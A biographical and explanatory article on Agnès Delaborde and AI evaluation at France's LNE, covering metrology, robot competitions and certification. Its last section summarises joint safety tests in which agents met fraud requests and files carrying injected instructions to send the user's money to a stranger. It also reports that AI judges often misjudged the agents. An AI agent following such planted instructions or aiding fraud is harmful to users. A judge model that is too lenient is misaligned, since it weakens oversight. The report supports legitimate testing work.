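# Agnès Delaborde: from speech-emotion research at LIMSI to heading AI evaluation at LNE

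## Her position, her career in outline, and what a measurement laboratory does

Agnès Delaborde heads the department for AI evaluation and cybersecurity at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. Her engineers test AI systems such as language software and robots. They decide what a system should be able to do, build a test for it, and report how well it did. Before this work, she did a doctorate at the computer science laboratory LIMSI on emotion in spoken exchanges between humans and robots.

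Most of what is public about her present job comes from one short biography, which exists in two copies. The OECD's copy, *Agnes Delaborde*, is undated. The other, *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), is dated 26 April 2025 and appeared on the site of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). It adds an affiliation with INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, to which LNE belongs. Both list her as head of the department for AI evaluation and cybersecurity, with a team of fifteen engineers and PhDs, plus a changing number of doctoral students, postdocs and trainees.

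It is unclear whether Delaborde's title still includes cybersecurity. In *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, a set of slides from 2025 or later, she calls herself only head of department for AI evaluation. This may be shorthand, but LNE also launched a cybersecurity subsidiary, BYCYB, in August 2025, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*, and it is unclear whether any of her department's work moved there. The most recent record of her is from July 2026, when Systematic Paris-Region's *Carte d'identité 2026* (2026) listed her under LNE's name but without her LNE title. No announcement of a new post had surfaced by early December 2026. Her full title is therefore confirmed for April 2025 and a fair assumption since.

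An undated advertisement on the job board Jobijoba, apparently LNE's, gives more detail than the biography about what the department covers. It describes a team of about fifteen that became known for evaluating language- and image-processing software. In recent years the team has also evaluated robots: medical devices, autonomous vehicles, and industrial robots that work alongside people. Delaborde has coordinated LNE projects in agricultural, industrial and medical robotics and in language processing.

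She also holds several roles outside the laboratory. Since 2017 she has sat on the steering committee of the data science and AI hub at Systematic Paris-Region, a "competitiveness cluster", which is a French type of regional network that joins companies with research bodies. She is one of the hub's four vice-presidents, responsible for "vision and foresight" and for its work on AI assessment. The post puts her among people who build and sell AI, as the other vice-presidents come from the association Hub France IA, the research institute IRT SystemX and the company Craft AI. According to Systematic, the hub supported 16 projects in 2025 and gave six of them its label.

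The biography is the only source for her other two roles. She represents LNE in RobAgri, the French agricultural robotics association, and she helps public bodies, including the Ministry of Labour and the nuclear safety authority (ASN), understand the regulatory requirements for AI. There is no record of when she advised them or on which questions.

### The career in outline

This outline lacks the dates when Delaborde joined LNE and became head of department. The earliest sign of her work with LNE staff is a 2020 workshop paper on testing AI through robot competitions. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists it under her name and those of Guillaume Avrin and Virginie Barbosa. The programme of the OECD's 2022 *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* lists Avrin as the person in charge of LNE's AI evaluation department. On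 26 January 2023 the French government (2023) announced his appointment as national coordinator for AI. Delaborde presumably took over some time after that, though the announcement did not name a successor.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| To 2013 | Doctorate at LIMSI |
| Undated | "Several years" with the national research centre CNRS and Sorbonne University, which may include the doctorate |
| Undocumented | Joins LNE |
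| 2017 | Joins the steering committee of Systematic's AI hub |
| 2020 | Workshop paper with Avrin and Barbosa |
| Undocumented, probably after January 2023 | Becomes head of department |
| April 2025 | SCAI gives her title as head of department, with INESIA as a second affiliation |
| July 2026 | Still a vice-president of the Systematic hub, for LNE |

### The laboratory

LNE began in 1901 as the Laboratoire national d'essais, a testing laboratory for industry inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris. A 1978 law made it an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*, a state body that sells services much as a company does, and put it under the ministry in charge of industry. In 2005 it became the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, kept its old initials, and began coordinating the ten laboratories that maintain France's national measurement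 references. This history comes from *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)*, by two government inspectors, de Mercey and Pillet (2025).

LNE does calibration, testing, certification, training and research. Commercial work for customers brought in €47.0 million of its €54.8 million turnover in 2024, and the inspectors remark that few bodies of its legal type earn so much of their own income. LNE employs a little under 600 people, roughly one in forty of them on Delaborde's team.

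LNE devises test methods for the authorities and also sells tests to manufacturers, a potential conflict of interest that affects how far an outsider should rely on its evaluations. Separate accounts keep the state subsidy out of the commercial business, and an ethics committee advises the director general on conflicts of interest. De Mercey and Pillet wanted that committee to report to the board instead.

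AI is a small but long-standing part of LNE's work. When INESIA opened in early 2025, LNE (2025) reported more than 15 years of experience and over 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. The inspectors found the AI research lively but the commercial returns slow to arrive, even though LNE had installed a platform for evaluating AI systems, expecting the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, to create demand.

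### What it means to measure something

Metrology is the science of measurement. LNE applies it in its largest contract, under which the Interior Ministry pays the laboratory about €2 million a year to check breathalysers.

A reading of 0.26 on one of these devices means nothing without a *unit*, an agreed amount to count in, which here is a milligram of alcohol per litre of breath. To learn whether the device reads correctly, a technician feeds it a gas of known alcohol content and records the difference between the known value and the reading. This comparison is *calibration*. (Correcting the device afterwards is a separate step.) Someone also had to measure the gas, using an instrument calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national reference. A result has *traceability* if an unbroken chain of such comparisons links it to that reference. Because of this chain, a court can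 treat readings from Lille and Marseille as comparable.

People also have to agree on a *reference method*, a procedure they trust more than the others. It is usually too slow or expensive for daily use, but laboratories check quicker methods against it. For the test gas, it might be a careful chemical analysis.

If the technician repeats the test ten times in an hour with the same gas and the same device, how closely the ten readings agree is their *repeatability*. If another laboratory then runs the test with its own staff and equipment, how closely the two laboratories' results agree is their *reproducibility*. A device can have good repeatability but poor reproducibility, for instance because one laboratory is colder than the other.

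Both ideas also apply to AI, though with some difficulty. For the ROSE Challenge, a French contest for weeding robots, Barbosa and Da Costa (2019), in *Le Challenge ROSE*, required repeatable performance measurements, reproducible experiments, equal treatment of contestants and comparable results. A field of weeds changes more from one day to the next than a bottle of gas does, which makes measurements harder to repeat.

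Even after all this care, some *uncertainty* remains. This is the range of values that the quantity could reasonably have, given the reading and how the technician obtained it. The composition of the gas is not known exactly, temperature affects the reading, and sensors drift. If the uncertainty on the reading of 0.26 is 0.02 either way and the legal limit is 0.25, the driver may be over or under the limit. Delaborde goes through much the same principles on her slides and asks what the counterpart of each would be in AI: which units, reference methods and reference values.

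### From a measurement to a certificate

An *evaluation* ends in a finding, for example that the breathalyser reads 3% too high at a given concentration. To judge whether the product is good enough, someone must also decide how much error is acceptable, which is one job of a *standard*. The English word has two meanings for which French has separate words. An *étalon* is a reference to measure against, like the gas, and a *norme* is a published document that contains agreed requirements or methods.

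*Conformity assessment* means showing that a product, a process or an organisation meets requirements set by a *norme*, a law or a contract. Manufacturers often assess their own goods. *Certification* is a narrower term for when an independent third party examines the evidence and attests in writing that the requirements are met. For some products, European law requires a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated for the task, and LNE acts as one. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, assesses the certifiers and test laboratories themselves. The LNE group held 39 Cofrac accreditations in 2025.

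These are easy to confuse in AI. LNE also issues process certificates, which confirm that a developer follows certain practices but do not show a buyer how often the finished product makes mistakes. Conversely, an evaluation can measure a success rate of 90% before anybody has decided whether 90% is good enough.

### An illustration: 90 passes in 100 tests

In an invented example, a voice-control system receives 100 recorded commands and carries out 90 correctly. How much does that score of 90% establish?

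The quantity of interest is not the score on these 100 recordings but the system's true success rate, p, over all the commands of this kind that it might receive. Another 100 recordings would have given a slightly different score. For n independent recordings, the scores scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% Wilson interval, a standard tool for proportions, contains every value of p that would put the observed score within 1.96 of these standard deviations. Solving that condition for p gives a centre and a half-width, where p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96:

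centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.90 and n = 100, z² is 3.84 and the shared divisor is 1.0384. The centre is (0.90 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.885. The square root is √(0.0009 + 0.000096) = 0.0316, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0316 / 1.0384 = 0.060. The interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

If a contract required a true success rate of at least 85%, this system's score of 90 would not yet be enough to show compliance. More testing would help, since 900 passes in 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 88% and 92%.

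More testing of the same sort does not reduce the uncertainties that the formula leaves out, which are often larger. The calculation assumes that the 100 recordings are a random draw from real use. Suppose that 80 of them came from a quiet studio, where the system passed 76, and 20 from a noisy workshop, where it passed 14, for a total of 90 passes. A customer who gives half of the commands in a workshop should expect a pass rate of 82.5% (the average of 95% and 70%), just below the bottom of the interval. The recordings are also not independent if one speaker supplied thirty of them.

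The score also depends on who decides what counts as a pass. If a second annotator (a person who labels the results) would reject six of the 90 passes and accept one of the ten failures, the score drops to 85 without any change in the system. The Wilson formula treats every label as correct, so it does not account for this disagreement.

Test conditions also matter, including the microphone, the software version, and whether the trial took place in a simulator or a real room. LNE can run several kinds of test at its site in Trappes, west of Paris. Delaborde explains on her slides that simulation can cover a wide range of situations and repeat them, while physical trials cover specific, controlled situations in a laboratory or a real environment. A system that passes 90 of 100 simulated cases may do better or worse on the physical ones, and only running them will show which.

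## From the research laboratory to robot trials and AI certification, 2014 to 2023

### Last papers at LIMSI and the move to LNE

For two years after her doctorate, Delaborde's papers still came from LIMSI. *Détection des états affectifs lors d'interactions parlées* (Devillers, Tahon and colleagues, 2014), which she co-wrote, lists two affiliations for her, LIMSI-CNRS and the Université Paris-Sorbonne. These probably account for the years with CNRS and Sorbonne University in *Agnes Delaborde*, since Paris-Sorbonne became part of Sorbonne University in 2018. A 2015 paper lists only LIMSI-CNRS for her. Her job title in these years is undocumented.

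An emotion detector is a program that estimates a speaker's mood from features of the voice, such as pitch and loudness. Researchers kept adding features, which made the detectors too slow for a robot that has to react to a speaker in live use. In the 2014 paper, Devillers and colleagues looked for a small set of features that could separate joy, sadness, anger and a neutral state across many kinds of voice. They used three collections of recordings, with more than 150 speakers aged from 16 to over 90, and also trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another. The energy in Bark bands, which are frequency bands that follow how the human ear divides up sound, did about as well as the standard feature set from a 2009 research competition. The paper also warns that a detector can score over 90% on actors' voices and still be very bad at recognising natural emotion.

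*Multimodal Data Collection of Human-Robot Humorous Interactions in the JOKER Project* (Devillers, Rosset and colleagues, 2015) describes sessions in which 37 volunteers sat in front of Nao, a small humanoid robot, in the LIMSI cafeteria. Each session lasted about half an hour and used three systems. The first ran automatically and picked riddles to suit the listener's emotions and apparent taste for jokes. In the second, volunteers guessed Nao's favourite dish, and a person typed in what they said because the team lacked a suitable French speech recogniser. In the third, an operator chose Nao's lines remotely. All the volunteers worked at LIMSI and met the systems in the same order, so their satisfaction scores cannot show whether they preferred a system or had simply warmed up. This matters less for the main aim of recording people laughing with a robot.

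Delaborde then moved to LNE, sometime before May 2018. The publication index *Agnès Delaborde* lists nothing for 2016 or 2017, but it also omits two later papers, so the gap may not be real. Her seat at Systematic dates from 2017, though it is unclear whom she represented at first. *Matics Software Suite* (Galibert, Bernard and colleagues, 2018) is the earliest firm evidence of her being at LNE. It lists her as one of five LNE authors, two years before her workshop paper with Avrin and Barbosa. LNE staff had shown a prototype of the software in 2016, and she is not listed as an author of that demonstration, which is weak evidence that she arrived after it.

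Matics is free software for evaluating language-processing systems. It has two parts: Datomatic organises the data, and Evalomatic compares a system's output with a reference prepared by a human expert. For speech transcription, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference. Evalomatic calculates the overall rate by adding up the errors and the words across all files before dividing. If a system makes 10 errors in a file of 100 words and 10 in a file of 1,000, its overall rate is 20/1,100, or 1.8%, whereas averaging the two files' rates, 10% and 1%, would give 5.5%. A user can then break the total down by file or speaker, and test whether a gap between two systems could be due to chance. Galibert and colleagues especially wanted to identify the factors that influence performance, for example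 by finding that a few speakers account for most of a system's errors.

### Weeding robots as a measurement problem

In a March 2018 report on AI, the French MP Cédric Villani proposed that LNE become the competent authority for evaluating AI systems, according to LNE's *Evaluating artificial intelligence* (2018). By then LNE had begun testing robots, which is much more awkward than testing transcription. In the ROSE Challenge, a four-year contest that started in January 2018, four teams built robots to remove weeds from rows of crops. The French ministries of agriculture, ecology and research launched it with the national research agency ANR, as part of a plan to halve pesticide use. LNE ran the evaluation with the agricultural research institute INRAE (Irstea when the contest began).

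Delaborde's documented part in ROSE is a paper for a meeting of the farm-machinery association AXEMA in February 2019. In *Boosting agricultural scientific research and innovation through challenges*, Avrin, Delaborde and colleagues (2019) presented the method for evaluating the robots in real fields and argued to farming specialists that such contests help innovation. It is undocumented whether ROSE was among the agricultural robotics projects she coordinated.

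Her colleagues later published the protocol in detail in *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021). The robots had to work within a strip 10 cm wide, centred on the line of crops. Between the rows a machine can hoe everything, and the organisers did that part themselves. Within the row, a robot has to kill weeds and spare crops a few centimetres away.

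The organisers planted the weeds themselves so that every team would face the same ones. They heat-treated the soil to get rid of natural weeds, then sowed maize or beans with four weed species, two spreading and two upright. In 2020 they used 27 weed seeds per metre of row. They allotted the plots at random. Each plot was 46.5 metres long, with 10 metres for adjusting the robot, 10 for testing the weeding tool, 23 for testing the whole robot, and buffers between them. A separate plot, weeded with chemicals, served as a reference.

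The evaluation had three tasks, which let the organisers work out why a robot failed:

- For *detection*, all the robots drove along the same shared rows, took pictures without weeding, and labelled the plants automatically. Trained annotators then labelled 250 randomly chosen images by hand for comparison.
- For *weeding action*, the organisers put a yellow plastic disc at the foot of each weed and a blue one at the foot of each crop plant. A robot with poor plant recognition could thus still show that its weeding tool worked.
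- For the *global* task there were no discs, and the robot had to detect, decide and weed by itself. Working speed and degree of automation also counted.

The two main metrics for the weeding tool were the percentage of weeds destroyed and the percentage of crop plants preserved. They need to be considered together, because a robot could destroy every weed by scraping the row bare, or preserve every crop plant by never lowering its tool.

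Even counting the weeds was difficult. *Robotics and sensors at the Service of Ecophyto* (Barbosa) gives the example of a count of up to 4,700 stems of ryegrass. Two trained operators counted independently, and a third stepped in if their totals differed by more than 10%. If a hypothetical plot has 200 weeds before a robot passes and 40 afterwards, the robot has destroyed 80%. But if each count could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 76% (44 left out of 180) to 84% (36 left out of 220), so a rival robot that scored 82% would not clearly be better.

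The organisers could not control the weather. Barbosa contrasts a fairly hot September 2019 with a fairly cold October 2020, when plants were missing where the organisers had sown them, and puts a question mark after the word "repeatability". Regnier and colleagues, however, describe the performance measurements as reproducible. Their precautions support comparisons between robots tested in the same week, since those robots all had the same weather. Comparisons between years are weaker, because a team that did better in 2020 than in 2019 may have improved its robot or may just have had easier plants. The chemically weeded plot gives some idea of how the season affected the crops, but it cannot show how a robot would have done in the previous year's field.

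### One method for four robot competitions

METRICS, a European project that LNE coordinated, extended this approach to other kinds of robot. It brought together 17 partners from eight countries. According to LNE, robot competitions such as RoboCup were already popular, but each had its own way of scoring, which made results hard to compare. The project aimed to supply one method that any competition could adapt.

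Delaborde wrote about this approach with Avrin and Barbosa in a 2020 workshop paper, "AI evaluation campaigns during robotics competitions: the METRICS paradigm". euRobotics' *METRICS project the story* (2022) refers readers to that paper for the competition method and suggests that the resulting benchmarks could be used in conformity assessment under the AI Act. Avrin coordinated the project in 2022, and Barbosa was coordinator when LNE reported on the finished project.

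As in ROSE, the METRICS method tests the parts of a robot separately from the whole. For a robot that fetches things for a person who cannot move around, one test might check whether it recognises the right object, and another whether it brings the object back. A robot can pass the first and fail the second if, for example, it recognises a cup but misjudges how far away it is. The evaluators used measurements or a human operator's results as the reference for a robot's results.

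Each competition also had two kinds of campaign. In the field campaigns, robots performed in a physical environment. In the "cascade" campaigns, teams ran their software on data that the organisers had collected in the field. Recorded data avoids part of the problem with the weather at Montoldre, the ROSE site, because a photograph of a bean plant stays the same from year to year and any number of teams can use it. But it can only be used to test perception, such as whether software finds a weed. Testing whether a robot can pull the weed out still has to be done in a field.

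After a dry run in 2021, there were two official rounds, in 2022 and 2023. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* gives the number of teams:

| Competition | What the robots did | Teams in the official rounds |
|---|---|---|
| HEART-MET | Assisted people in healthcare settings | 22 over both rounds |
| RAMI | Inspected structures from the air and under water | 13, then 23 |
| ACRE | Weeded crops, building on ROSE | 10, then 11 |
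| ADAPT | Assembled parts collaboratively | 7, then 8 |

LNE counted 22 robots in the field in 2022 and 30 in 2023. Nearly 40 teams submitted results for the virtual campaigns. These figures show that the method was usable in four quite different settings, but it is harder to judge from them whether it made scores comparable between competitions.

Delaborde kept some connection with the weeding work. She and seven others wrote a 2024 paper on new datasets for weed identification, which is in the project's publication list in CORDIS's *Metrological Evaluation and Testing of Robots in International CompetitionS*. Her other papers from 2021 to 2023 were mostly about machine learning in systems where errors are dangerous. Several deal with "human-in-the-loop" learning, in which a person helps to guide the system's training. One from 2021 is about using explanations of an AI system's decisions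 to help an outside evaluator.

### Certifying how developers work

The ROSE evaluation of robots on one job in two crops required four years, four hectares and people trained to count plants. Few buyers of AI could afford anything similar. LNE therefore also offers to certify how a developer works, a service Delaborde described in a set of slides titled *AI Processes Certification*. The slides are undated, but their web address at the engineering school Télécom Paris suggests they are from May 2023.

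She compares three kinds of certification. *Process certification* covers how a developer designs, builds, tests and maintains an AI function. *Product certification* covers how the function behaves under test. *People certification* covers whether those who develop or use AI are competent. She lists three obstacles to product certification: every sector has its own requirements, testing is expensive, and test methods may be lacking. She cites precedents for trusting a process, including management-system certificates, the aerospace industry and the CE marking of medical devices.

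LNE's scheme is voluntary and applies to machine learning, including hybrids of machine learning and expert rules. It sets objectives and leaves the choice of technical solution to the developer, who has to document and justify it. The requirements fall under four processes:

| Process | Purpose | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Turn a need into functional specifications | Acceptance criteria agreed with the customer; a preliminary risk analysis |
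| Development | Build a version that is ready for evaluation | Representative, well-annotated data; checks for overfitting (learning the training examples too closely); archived models |
| Evaluation | Check the system against its specifications before deployment | A documented protocol; repeatable measurements; tests in real operating conditions; separate roles for developers and evaluators |
| Maintenance | Keep the system within its specifications in use | Control of any learning after deployment; communication with users |

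In an audit, LNE first examines the application, then visits the developer and records any failures to meet the requirements. A committee judges the developer's remedies, then decides whether to grant the certificate. Follow-up audits come after 12 and 24 months, and a recertification audit every three years.

Delaborde says that the scheme is "not meant to certify the AI product itself", but also that it guarantees correct design and contributes to a trustworthy product. Two companies selling voice-control software could both be certified even if one had agreed with its customers that 80% of commands must succeed and the other 99%. Both could meet every requirement in the table, because the developer and customer agree on the acceptance criteria themselves. The certificate gives a buyer some reason to believe that each company tested its software properly, but it does not show which product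 works better.

The scheme partly fills this gap with a product sheet, where the developer states the intended use, operating limits and performance. Buyers can compare the performance figures, but these come from tests the developer chose, and LNE has audited the procedure behind them without necessarily repeating the tests. A buyer for whom a few percentage points matter would also need an independent evaluation.

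The OECD's *Guillaume Avrin*, a speaker profile from 2022, credits the scheme to a working group of about fifteen industrial companies, coordinated by Avrin. There is no sign that Delaborde wrote it. Her slides describe a process that ran from September 2020 to September 2021 and included seven meetings of a working group, a public enquiry on a first version, mock audits and a second version.

### European standards and the succession to Avrin

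A scheme like this has to coexist with official standards. The AI Act states its requirements in fairly general terms, and European standards should give developers the detail. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for those standards. Its international counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

LNE has been active in AI standardisation. Avrin headed the French delegation to JTC 21, and the METRICS team sent the committee proposals on how to evaluate robots and organise competitions. LNE also takes part in the AI commission of AFNOR, the French standards body. In her 2023 slides, Delaborde put the development of evaluation standards first among LNE's AI activities, but there is no known record of her sitting on JTC 21 or SC 42, and her biography mentions no standards committee.

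The European standards have been delayed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more. The published documents included EN 18286, on quality management systems for the AI Act. The standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and dataset quality were still drafts.

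EN 18286 is the closest to LNE's certification standard, since both concern a developer's organisation and procedures. The two are separate documents, so a company with LNE's certificate would still have to check its procedures against EN 18286.

By the time of her certification slides, which she signs as head of the AI evaluation department, Delaborde had taken over from Avrin. He had held the post since at least November 2020, when he gave the talk *Review of Challenge Initiatives* (Avrin, 2020). *Evaluation campaigns* (Avrin, 2023), published on 10 February 2023, is part of a longer piece whose byline also calls him head, but he may have written that byline before the government announced his new job on 26 January. The handover therefore most likely took place between late January and May 2023.

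The department's name had also changed. Avrin's title in 2020 and 2022 mentioned only the evaluation of AI, while Delaborde's added cybersecurity. On her slides, she puts LNE's total at more than 950 evaluated systems, the same figure Avrin gave in November 2020. The number was probably out of date by 2023, and it is a poor measure of how busy the department was when she took charge.

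## Heading AI evaluation as France builds an AI safety institute, 2023 to 2026

### From an agreement with Inria to INESIA

Delaborde had run the department for about a year when LNE took on a role in national AI safety work. In May 2024, LNE signed a framework agreement with Inria, the national research institute for computer science, to set up a programme and a centre for AI evaluation. LNE's *AI* (2024) lists three aims. The partners would identify security risks and develop methods and metrics for testing general-purpose models. They would offer companies and public bodies new tests and test facilities, giving priority to systems covered by the AI Act. They would organise a recurring international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform set tasks.

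INESIA opened on 31 January 2025. It brings together LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to LNE, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise lead it together. Its missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to secure advanced models and to support regulation.

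LNE's role within INESIA as of 2026 is harder to establish. The most detailed public evidence comes from two international tests, described below, but their reports credit the French work to "France AISI" as a whole, so LNE's share is unclear. In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). It shares the name "AI Evaluation" with the programme planned in the 2024 agreement, but this does not show that LNE receives any of the money.

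### Her case for a metrology of AI

Delaborde asks what units and reference values AI could have in her slides for a 25-minute talk at a seminar on AI in mechanical engineering. The event page for the talk, *IA en métrologie et métrologie de l'IA* (2025), dates it to 4 June 2025. She had made much the same case twice before. In October 2024 she presented *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology* (Delaborde, 2024) to the directors of national metrology institutes. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) lists the AI session among the most popular of that meeting in *NMI Directors' Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024). The fullest version is from her talk at the Académie des technologies on 10 January 2024. The proceedings, *Métrologie appliquée au numérique et à l'innovation* (Grenon, 2024), give her argument in prose, and each speaker approved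 the transcript of their own part.

She starts from the premise that regulators and customers need dependable figures, while people often regard AI evaluation as empirical, subjective and prone to accumulating uncontrolled uncertainties. Even the word "performance" is ambiguous. It can mean that a system tells a dog from a cat, respects the constraints of a trade, withstands attacks and breakdowns, or makes a company more productive. She then asks how each principle of metrology would apply to AI evaluation.

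The first is units, because the International System of Units has none for AI performance. She told the academy that there is no consensus on the criteria already in use. She praised the OECD's catalogue of AI metrics but added that the metrics do not work for every application and that their results can be hard to interpret. For example, two systems with a 5% word error rate are equally good only if they transcribed equally difficult recordings.

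On calibration, Delaborde asks whether to rely on formal proof or testing, and how to calibrate a simulated test bench. She regards mathematical proofs of a system's performance as a research topic that may not fully meet the needs of industrial regulation, so her department chose testing. The test bench then needs calibrating, which is harder for a simulation than for the physical parts of a mechanical bench. A technician can check a force sensor with a known weight, but checking simulated fog would require comparing the same camera's performance in simulated and real fog at many densities.

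Traceability requires reference methods, and specialists disagree about which to use because AI has many applications and settings. It also matters whether the object under test is one system or a set of them. To assess uncertainty, Delaborde asks which factors influence the result and in what conditions the AI is supposed to work. For instance, lighting strongly affects a smart camera, so a tester can vary the light and measure the effect. She said that most of the time nobody knows exactly which factors matter.

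Measuring accuracy requires reference values, which are especially hard to define for chatbots. Delaborde noted that one can sometimes show that an answer from ChatGPT is wrong, but it is hard to establish that an answer is good. A request for advice may have many good answers, unlike a transcription, which can be compared with a reference text.

Her last two principles are adaptation to new technology and conformity assessment. Because AI changes quickly, evaluators may want to borrow good practice from older fields. LNE tried this by applying machine-safety standards to safety components that contain AI, to see whether they could be certified. The components could pass if the assessor applied the standards mechanically, but the standards lacked many checks that AI specifically needs.

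Nicolas Fischer, who heads LNE's department for data science and uncertainty, described a partial answer to the uncertainty problem at the same session. Retraining a neural network changes its predictions somewhat. Measuring this spread well would ideally involve retraining the network 1,000 or 10,000 times, but a single run can take several days. LNE's researchers instead search locally around an existing solution, which avoids most of the retraining. This helps developers who have access to the network, but outside testers of commercial chatbots usually lack that access.

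The audience pressed Delaborde on what she was measuring. One participant suggested that LNE should concentrate on how well AI imitates its training examples. She replied that LNE had started that way but had to work within the AI Act, which has its own definition of AI. The participant called that definition a dream, and she agreed but said that LNE had to adapt. When asked whether the Act's requirements correspond to measurable things, she said that they did not and that the harmonised European standards would go into detail.

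She returned to the subject on 17 February 2026 in UNESCO's *Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a 33-minute podcast about the gaps between new benchmarks and what regulators need.

### The LE.IA test platforms

LNE has been buying equipment for AI tests since 2020, with French and European money. It groups the results under the name LE.IA (from *Laboratoire Evaluation IA*). Delaborde presents four platforms:

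| Platform | How it works | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| LE.IA Simulation | Tests the AI in a simulated environment | Many situations, which LNE can repeat exactly |
| LE.IA Immersion | Projects a simulated scene around a physical robot | Many situations, with the robot's physical limits included |
| LE.IA Action | Tests the product physically, in a laboratory or a real environment | Precise, controlled situations |
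| Database tests | Compare the system's output with prepared data | Detailed statistical analysis |

LNE originally bought the simulation bench for autonomous vehicles and now also uses it for medical and agricultural robots. Immersion, which was due to open at Trappes in 2024, fills a gap between the simulated and physical tests, because a real sensor has to perceive the scene and a real robot has to react. It could also help with the calibration problem by letting LNE compare results from the same scenario on two platforms, though whether LNE does this is undocumented.

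In January 2024 Delaborde said that LNE was aiming for accreditation of some of these tests under standard 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories. She also mentioned work with the Interior Ministry on whether the video-surveillance systems for the Paris Olympics complied with the law. Those systems have a narrow task. The platforms are less obviously suited to a general-purpose chatbot, for which only the database tests are clearly suitable.

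### How she describes the risks

Delaborde's slides from October 2024 describe the risks of generative AI, and her slides from June 2025 describe the risks of AI in general in almost the same words. She calls the economic, societal, political and safety-related dangers real, but says their exact nature is poorly defined, including whether they are realistic or probable. Her examples are deepfakes, the manipulation of information and the false statements that models produce. She considers effective technical and regulatory guardrails indispensable because anyone can easily use these systems. She adds that the media strongly influence public opinion and can affect political decisions, and concludes that clear and reliable information about risks and performance is essential.

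She is arguing for measurement more than making a forecast. People who think catastrophe is likely could agree with her, as could people who think fake videos are the main problem. She does not mention AI escaping human control, but a single slide is poor evidence that she dismisses the possibility.

### The Singapore Consensus

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which does cover loss of control, sets out research priorities for AI safety after the April 2025 conference in Singapore. It lists Delaborde among its contributors as "France INESIA (LNE)".

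Their section on metrology has a lot in common with her talks. They criticise current ways of assessing AI risk for lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, and describe three ways a test can be invalid. It can reward skill at taking tests instead of the ability in question, its results may not carry over to real use, or it may fail to capture an abstract idea such as deception. They call for research into quantitative risk assessment designed for AI. Better measurement would allow more reliable comparisons between systems and reduce the need for large safety margins.

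There is no evidence that Delaborde wrote this section. A planning committee of eight, which did not include her, prepared a draft, and more than 100 participants had the chance to comment. Contributors spoke as individuals, so the text does not commit LNE or INESIA. The fact that she is listed does not show that she agrees with every passage.

The second edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), followed a meeting in May 2026. Its list of contributors includes someone from Inria but not Delaborde. The list is of conference participants, so she may not have attended. The edition has no separate section on metrology, but it still calls for better quality, documentation and reproducibility in benchmarks.

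### Joint tests with other countries

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises, and Delaborde is named as a contributor to the second and third. The second took place in February 2025, just after INESIA opened. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested whether two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests as reliably in nine other languages as in English. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in the other languages. The institutes also used a third model as an automatic judge, which showed promise but still needed human checks in subtle cases.

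The third exercise, in July 2025, was about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, published the results in January 2026. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was a larger, closed model and Model B a smaller one with downloadable weights. The tools were simulated, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. The tasks, which concerned fraud or leaks of sensitive information, came in three kinds:

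| Kind of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Invent an identity and apply for a social security number | The agent refuses |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | The agent does not carry out the malicious instruction |
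| The user's request is harmless but vague or risky | Post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password | The agent does the task safely or asks for clarification |

Human annotators judged each agent's whole course of action, including its reasoning and its use of tools. The *pass rate* is the share of all tasks that they marked as passes. Two other models, C and D, judged the same material. The *discrepancy rate* is the share of tasks on which a model judge and the human disagreed about whether the agent had passed, excluding tasks that the humans could not assess.

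Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across the languages, with a mean of 46%. Model B's ranged from 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. These are poor results, but Model B's 77% failure rate may include cases where it did no harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools for one. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Incompetence could also help an agent pass, because some agents treated a malicious instruction as ordinary text and never acted on it.

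The model judges were not very reliable. Model C disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

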